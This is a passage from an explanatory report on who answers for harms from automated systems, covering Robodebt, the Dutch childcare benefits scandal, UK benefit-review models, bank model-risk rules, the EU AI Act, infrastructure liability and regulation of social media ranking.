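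Correcting one record may not be enough if other organisations have copied it. Many British banks share a database run by the fraud-prevention body Cifas, where a fraud marker can stay for up to six years. Several banks may refuse a person who has a wrong marker. That person has to get the bank that filed it, or Cifas, to remove it. If they fail, they can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects someone's data must also tell anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

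The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as for lost money, but the person must prove actual damage. Proving it often takes more effort than the sum justifies. HMRC paid 51 wrongly treated child benefit claimants an average of about £63 each.

Compensation can also take years. From 2013 to 2015, an automated system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. It used fixed rules rather than a learned model. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that no employee had checked and found 93% of them wrong. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that the victims could sue for damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

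Preventing the errors wouldn't satisfy everyone. The Max Planck Society describes surveys in which many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if an AI were equally fast and accurate.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a calculation without machine learning. Its software compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records, then divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

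Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported no income. Averaged over the whole year, their earnings were A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. They would get a debt notice unless they could produce old payslips or bank statements.

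Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. At its height, the automated scheme sent around 20,000 letters a week. It began as a pilot in 2015 and continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaged income had no legal basis. By then the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million.

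The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and described how officials had ignored or hidden legal advice that the scheme was unlawful. This new evidence led to a further A$475 million settlement in 2025. The public service's own investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. The service could not fine or demote those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

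### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they contained errors. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why they had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority later found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and judged this discriminatory.

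Staff, not the model, decided whether parents had committed fraud and calculated what they owed. They followed a reading of the law that could require parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Staff also targeted groups of families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. It is therefore unclear how many of the families would have escaped without the model.

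A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had done the parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned a month later. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because one public body paid another, the fines cost taxpayers nothing overall and punished no individual. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case.

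In both countries, the state eventually paid and few of the people responsible lost much. Ministers suffered more in the Netherlands, although the cabinet had only two months left before an election. A more accurate model would not have helped in either case unless the law, or how officials applied it, had also changed. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, and the Dutch demands for full repayment would have been just as harsh for families chosen at random. Somebody with the power to act on the first complaints and tribunal defeats might have stopped both schemes earlier.

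### The British test of 2026

In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what share of those referrals it had upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as men and women. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures on outcomes.

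Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for a review program called Targeted Case Review. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people with low incomes. The DWP says that staff will make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true, because the government does not class Universal Credit reviews as fraud investigations, according to an official note to *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments*. But a review can require claimants to hand over bank statements, and an employee who finds something suspicious can refer the case onwards. The October answer was therefore less informative than it looked, because the word "directly" does not rule out such a referral.

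The reviews affect far more people than fraud investigations do. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years. The law gives them little help in questioning how the DWP chose them. Being picked for a review may not count as a significant decision, and a person decides what happens next, so the safeguards for automated decisions probably don't apply.

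Even before this test, the DWP used automation and data matching to choose cases. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the Child Poverty Action Group, cites the department's estimate that about 30% of reviewed claims would be incorrect. At that rate, about 700 of every 1,000 people reviewed have done nothing wrong and received the right amount. A useful test would therefore compare the model with the existing method on similar claims, and the published results would include the share of correct claims selected in each group.

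The DWP's record with an older model gives some reason for caution. Since 2021 the department has used machine learning to flag risky requests for an advance, a loan that supports new claimants until their first payment. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, it put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff then rejected, or at most about £700 per request. The department says its wider controls have prevented much more fraud. But the rejections do not prove fraud, since staff had seen the flags and some may simply have accepted them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who called the case an example of why departments must be open about machine learning.

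### How banks govern their models

Banks began to supervise their models formally long before governments wrote laws on AI. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which became a template for much of the industry. The regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent reviewers validate them, monitor them in use and make the board responsible for the whole process.

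The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The British counterpart, SS1/23, is set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) and took effect in May 2024. It now differs considerably from the US guidance.

| | US guidance of 2026 | UK's SS1/23 |
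|---|---|---|
| Mainly meant for | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they need |
| Fixed-rule systems | Outside its scope | Banks should consider applying the relevant parts to complex, important ones |
| Validators | Need enough independence to stay objective | Take no part in development and have no stake in approval |
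| The board | No detailed duties | Approves the policy and appoints an accountable person |
| Checks on compliance | No criticism from supervisors for departing from the guidance | Self-assessment at least once a year, available to the regulator on request |

American supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance applied to banks with at least $1 billion in assets and that many banks had treated it as more rigid than regulators intended. Some of the resulting paperwork was probably wasted. But under the new guidance, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, and no longer on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Rigour is much harder for an examiner to check than whether validators report to the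 head of the team that built the model.

A large American bank would list a new fraud model in its inventory and state the model's purpose. Because the model screens every card payment, it would count as highly material. Validators would review its assumptions and training data, normally before its first use. The bank would then compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and recalibrate or rebuild it if performance fell too far. This comparison is harder for blocked payments because the bank often can't observe whether they were fraudulent, a problem known as selective labels.

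Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that their models share, such as reliance on the same data. A bank that does this could catch a faulty credit file that distorts several of its own models, but not one that distorts the models of five different banks.

The guidance leaves some odd gaps in scope. A simple rule that blocks every payment from a certain country is not a "model" under the American definition, even if it harms many customers. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It leaves unclear whether this exclusion covers a fraud detector built on a large model that learned by predicting customers' next transactions. The regulators plan to ask banks for information on their use of AI, and until they issue further guidance, banks must rely on their general risk management.

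Banks also have to answer for models they buy. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Suppliers often keep their code and training data secret, but the American guidance still calls for banks to understand a purchased model's design and monitor its results. SS1/23 also covers purchased models.

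SS1/23 itself has barely changed. In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that following SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use internal models. In the companion notice, *LIAF01/26* (2026), the authority tells the banks covered by the notice to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well.

Both documents are mainly about risks to the bank. The American text defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. By that standard, even the very low threshold in the BBVA example could count as well governed, because most of the harm falls on other people.

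British consumer rules fill part of this gap. The Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for their areas. The FCA commissioned Sheldon Mills to review whether AI called for changes, and his review reported in July 2026. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification for AI that acts autonomously. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement to follow, because the regulator has found failings at more than 200 firms.

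### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding who receives, keeps or must repay public benefits | High-risk |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring entry |
| Safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supply | High-risk |

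A bank's fraud detector may freeze someone's account, but it is exempt from the strictest rules because lawmakers did not want to obstruct fraud prevention. The exemption is reasonable for a declined card payment, which the customer can often fix with a phone call. It is harder to defend for a closed account, which can disrupt a person's life as much as a refused loan. The GDPR applies in both cases.

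A system like Smart Check is more likely to count as high-risk, because the exemption concerns financial fraud and belongs to the entry on credit. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, and a city might argue that its model qualifies because it only chooses whom to investigate. But this second exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to predict things such as someone's behaviour or reliability.

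For infrastructure, a component meets the definition if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A model that monitors the pressure in a water main could qualify, but one that forecasts electricity demand for a trading desk usually would not.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent people with enough authority. None of these duties sets a minimum share of errors to catch, so a company could comply with all of them and still have reviewers who rarely catch errors.

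Suppliers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days if somebody dies. Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights also count as serious incidents. One wrongly flagged claimant would probably not lead to a report, but a pattern of discrimination might.

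If an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms someone, that person has the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike the right in article 22, this one applies even when a human made the final decision. It doesn't cover infrastructure.

Almost none of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The duties for the uses in the table now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, they start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore describes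 the Act as partly in force.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since the EU mostly bought itself time. Someone whose benefits are cut by a faulty model in 2027 would have the opposite complaint, that the law contains useful rights that don't apply yet.

The Act also doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's comparison of travel records. Their victims would have to rely on privacy law, benefits law and the courts, as they did.

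### Who is responsible when infrastructure fails

Nobody fined FirstEnergy for the 2003 blackout, because the North American grid's reliability standards were voluntary. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes them, a federal regulator approves them, and the maximum fine exceeds $1 million per violation per day.

One of the standards addresses almost exactly what failed that afternoon. It requires the companies that operate transmission lines to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm program stops working. Another requires them to keep trees a minimum distance from their lines.

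These duties bind the companies that own and operate the grid, whatever software they use. A company that let a learned model filter its alarms would still have to meet the standards, and couldn't excuse a violation by blaming the model. The standards don't bind the model's supplier, but they require operators to manage the security risks of what they buy, so suppliers face these demands mostly through contracts.

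The EU's main law on network security, the NIS2 directive, covers energy, water, transport and several other sectors. Operators must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and management must approve the measures and can be held liable for breaches. After a significant incident, an operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Incidents include accidental failures as well as attacks, so a faulty model update that took a water company's control system offline could qualify, but a model that slowly became less accurate probably wouldn't.

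Suppliers have direct duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The rest of the act, including the duty to design products securely, applies from December 2027. The act deals with security, so it wouldn't help much with a detector that simply misses worn bearings.

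A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume one if the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove.

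Suppose a defective pump controller floods a street. A family could claim from the controller's manufacturer for their ruined furniture, but the workshop next door couldn't use the directive to claim for its machines, because it doesn't cover property used only for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone whose bank wrongly froze their account couldn't use it either. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

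Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. They also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases. A utility that loses money because of a bad model will therefore usually depend on its contract with the supplier, and suppliers commonly cap their liability in these contracts.

Outside these laws, much of the advice specific to AI is voluntary, including the guidance from CISA and its partners on known good states, fallbacks and one-way data flows. The gap in binding rules is widest for American water companies. All but the smallest must assess their risks and write emergency plans, but they have no equivalent of the electric grid's enforceable standards. If a company let a machine-learning model control its chemical dosing and the water became unsafe, regulators would still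 punish it under general drinking water laws, but only after the failure.

These duties are hard to enforce without records. CISA and its partners acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one. A utility that can't reconstruct what its model did may be unable to defend itself to a regulator or prove that its supplier was at fault.

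## Who can hold platforms to account for their ranking?

Unlike many utilities, social media companies keep detailed records of what their systems did, but outsiders rarely see them. EU regulators can now demand these records, and the companies also face lawsuits and scrutiny from independent researchers. Still, by early December 2026 the EU had not fined any company for how it ranks posts.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

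The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use every month. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the duties. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's summary (Peers, 2026).

All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which "main parameters" decide what they recommend, and why some matter more than others. But the law firm Freshfields notes that they don't have to list every parameter or reveal the weights. In the earlier example of three invented posts, cutting the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 moved the political argument from first place to last. A company that only listed its parameters in order of importance could publish the same list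 before and after that change, because a reply would still count for more than a like and less than a copied link.

The largest services must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. For example, that version could show posts in chronological order or the most popular videos in a country. Amazon challenged this duty along with its own designation, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025).

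The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easier to find. Private groups can therefore enforce parts of the Digital Services Act without waiting for the European Commission.

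Each year, the largest services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including those from the design of their recommenders, and take effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children or to people's mental health. The company chooses and pays an outside auditor to check whether it met its duties, and publishes the results.

Researchers can ask for data that is already public on a platform. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, which for most of these companies is Ireland's.

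The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that turnover, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

### What the Commission has decided about ranking

The European Commission keeps a dated list of its actions under the DSA. These are the main ones on ranking or addictive design.

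| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for watching videos in the TikTok Lite app | Binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU |
| 26 January 2026 | X | Recommender systems and the chatbot Grok | Investigation |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
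| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

In a preliminary finding, the Commission accuses a company of a violation and gives its reasons. The company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The only final result in the table concerns a rewards program rather than a feed.

In its preliminary February findings, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls take time and skill to set up. TikTok called the findings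 "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar objections to Meta's apps. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but doesn't specify how much less. A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

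The November finding deals most directly with ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

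The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu 10 months after issuing preliminary findings, AliExpress, another marketplace, after 13 months, and X after 17. At the same pace, it would make a final decision on TikTok's addictive design between December 2026 and July 2027, and the company could then appeal.

### Fines for other failures

The Commission's fines so far add up to €870 million, all for breaches of other duties.

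| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers | €120 million fine |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Risks from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | €550 million fine |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments |
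| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

X's fine has some bearing on ranking, because researchers need data to study ranking. Meta has four months to carry out its promises on reporting and appeals, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports millions of scam advertisements, which people in the EU saw billions of times.

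A July 2026 finding on TikTok's accounts for minors falls between the two groups. It mainly concerns privacy settings, but in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission also objects that TikTok can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user.

### Do the addictive-design cases have a legal basis?

The DSA never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the cases against TikTok and Meta may therefore fail in court. A public authority can punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it had to do, and "assess and mitigate systemic risks" doesn't obviously mean "disable autoplay". The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors. Morgan thinks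 it issued the findings partly to open a negotiation in which the companies might offer to redesign their apps.

An earlier post on Verfassungsblog (2026) was more favourable and thought the TikTok findings might be a "game-changer" for users' wellbeing.

Morgan's objection is stronger against the remedies than against the complaint about risk assessments. The act explicitly requires companies to consider how the design of their recommenders affects systemic risks, so TikTok could have foreseen that it would have to study repeated recommendations. It had less reason to expect an order to remove infinite scroll.

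The remedies also need testing. On the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied, videos telling people to go to bed led to more late-night use. The Commission could ask a company to try screen-time breaks on a random group of users before requiring them for everyone.

### What the risk reports reveal

In its risk assessment for 2025, TikTok acknowledges that its feed can narrow what people see and that repeated videos on one theme may harm them even if each video is within the rules. TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content" and uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes.

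Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's report doesn't give enough evidence to judge whether dispersion works. TikTok combines rabbit holes with other problems, such as dangerous challenges and excessive use, and gives them all a single risk rating, which is medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager 50 permitted ones about loneliness. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

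A holdout group of accounts without dispersion would provide more useful evidence. TikTok could report, for example, that 4% of teenagers' accounts with dispersion received more than 20 videos about sadness in any 100, compared with 9% of those in the holdout group. These numbers are invented, but TikTok has the data to calculate real ones.

Risk reports for 2026 began to appear in late November. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual deepfakes cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced some. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports assess companies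 against the risks listed in the act and don't establish whether users are safe.

Platforms pay the firms that audit them, but the audits are tougher than one might expect. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors examined 19 services in 2024 and reached at least one negative conclusion about every service except Wikipedia. A single failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, though, so these results don't show how serious the failures were. Some auditors also reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated the site's protection of minors as non-compliant for the second year in a row.

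Civil society groups want more detail in platforms' risk assessments. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) argues that the assessments still need strengthening to be meaningful tools for transparency.

### Britain's rules on children's feeds

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves companies largely free to recommend legal content to adults, but it sets detailed duties to protect children. Services that children are likely to use must aim to prevent them from seeing pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from other harmful content, such as bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts.

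Ofcom, the regulator, turned these duties into codes of practice that took effect on 25 July 2025. Services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk should keep posts likely to be in the most harmful group out of children's feeds and make other harmful posts much less prominent. Large services should also let children say they don't want to see a recommended post. A company can use other measures if they protect children just as well.

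These rules depend on a system that estimates users' ages and another that detects harmful posts, and both make mistakes. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 posts are harmful, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would hide 450 harmful posts and 995 harmless ones, perhaps including some by people describing their recovery from an eating disorder. The mistakes may still be worth accepting, because hiding a post usually harms a child much less than freezing an account harms a bank customer.

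Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its fines in 2025 were far smaller and did not concern ranking. They included £20,000 for the message board 4chan, which had ignored requests for information, and £1 million for a pornography company with inadequate age checks. In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed that platforms keep suspected illegal posts out of recommendations until somebody has reviewed them.

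### Does American law protect ranking?

Two laws make it hard to sue or regulate an American platform over its feed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of something another person wrote. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to interfere with speech, including a publisher's choice of what to print.

Courts disagree about whether section 230 covers recommendations. A ten-year-old girl died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. In 2024 a federal appeals court let her mother's lawsuit go ahead because it considered the recommendation to be TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court ruled that section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had radicalised a mass murderer. The Supreme Court left the question open in 2023, when it decided Gonzalez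 v. Google on other grounds.

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it ranks posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether this also applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. Most feeds combine the two approaches. X, for example, ranks posts mostly by predicting users' reactions, but it also filters out spam and violent posts.

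Critics accuse the platforms of contradicting themselves by describing a feed as their own expression under the First Amendment and as other people's speech under section 230. The platforms can reasonably answer that a newspaper expresses a view by choosing which letters to print, even though readers wrote them, and that section 230 protects choices about what to publish. This answer is less convincing for a system that recommends whatever keeps a child watching, because it is hard to say what view the company is expressing.

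In 2024 California and New York passed laws that bar platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These are, broadly, feeds that select posts using data about the user. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. It reasoned that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works, so each company would have to bring its own challenge. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which were still a proposal in late 2025. These laws are a reasonable precaution, but the best-known experiments don't show whether a chronological feed would make teenagers happier.

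### The trials of 2026

Some families have tried to get around section 230 by suing over an app's design instead of the posts in it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

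A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies have appealed, according to two ABC News reports from July 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*.

The award is tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a test for thousands of similar ones, and a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it can't show how much ranking contributed to the harm, because the jury also heard about features such as infinite scroll and notifications. The appeals matter more than the money because they may decide whether plaintiffs can avoid section 230 by suing over design.

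Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, and Meta said it would appeal. That case was mainly about child sexual exploitation and Meta's public statements about safety, so it has less to do with ranking.

### How outsiders test a feed

Courts and regulators need evidence that doesn't come only from the companies. The simplest way to get it is to create test accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. In 2023 Amnesty International set up TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds who showed an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos they received were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts with no such interest. This is good evidence that the feed could respond to a child's interest in mental health with a concentrated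 stream of potentially harmful videos. But the test can't measure how many children this happens to, because a program that rewatches every sad video may behave unlike any real teenager.

Real users can donate their data instead. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues analysed the viewing histories of 347 users, who could request them from TikTok under privacy law. They estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos each user saw reflected interests the user had already shown. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a viewing history doesn't include the videos that TikTok considered but didn't show.

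A browser extension can also change the feed. Piccardi and colleagues used one to rerank hostile posts on X, and this slightly changed how people felt about the other political party. Researchers can run such experiments without a platform's permission and get direct evidence of cause and effect. However, an extension doesn't work in the phone apps that most people use, and it can only rearrange posts that the platform has already sent.

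A platform's own data can cover far more people than any of these methods. Twitter had long kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, and its staff used this group in a study with academics (Huszár and colleagues, 2022). In six of the seven countries they examined, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's data are complete. Facebook admitted in 2021 that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users.

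The DSA's new route to internal data should help, because a regulator, rather than the company, approves the researchers. A researcher could use test accounts to find a possible rabbit hole, then request data on how many real users received a similar sequence of recommendations.

### Secrecy, gaming and free expression

Companies say they keep their ranking formulas secret mainly because competitors could copy them and spammers could exploit them. The DSA partly accommodates both concerns. Companies can remove confidential information from the reports they publish, and they can ask a regulator to change a researcher's data request if it would expose trade secrets.

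The worry that disclosure would help competitors seems weaker for weights than for the rest of the system. A rival that knew that X gives a reply a weight of 5 would still need a model to predict replies and data to train it. Other companies would also struggle to argue that no platform could survive publishing its weights, since X has published its own.

Gaming the ranking is a more serious problem. After X published its formula, people wrote articles on which reactions are worth most. But users wrote posts to attract replies long before then, and they can learn what works by trial and error. Publishing the weights mostly gives the same knowledge to people without the means to experiment. Publishing the rules for detecting spam and fake accounts probably does more damage, because a small hint can help someone avoid detection.

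A company could give regulators and auditors its current weights in confidence and publish them after a delay of, say, six months, during which the public would have to trust the auditors. It could also publish test results, such as how many teenagers see long runs of videos about dieting. The public would learn more from these results than from a list of weights, and the results would be harder to exploit.

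Regulating ranking can also threaten free expression, because large fines over lawful posts may lead companies to demote more of them than necessary. To avoid showing someone one sad video after another, TikTok first has to decide which videos are about sadness, and some of those may comfort a lonely viewer. A regulator could reduce this risk by limiting how often any one theme repeats while keeping each video available in search.

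Rules on autoplay and screen-time breaks don't require anyone to judge a post, and a feed without profiling adds an option without removing any. Isola expects the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to give users more choices, since it may require companies to let them switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.
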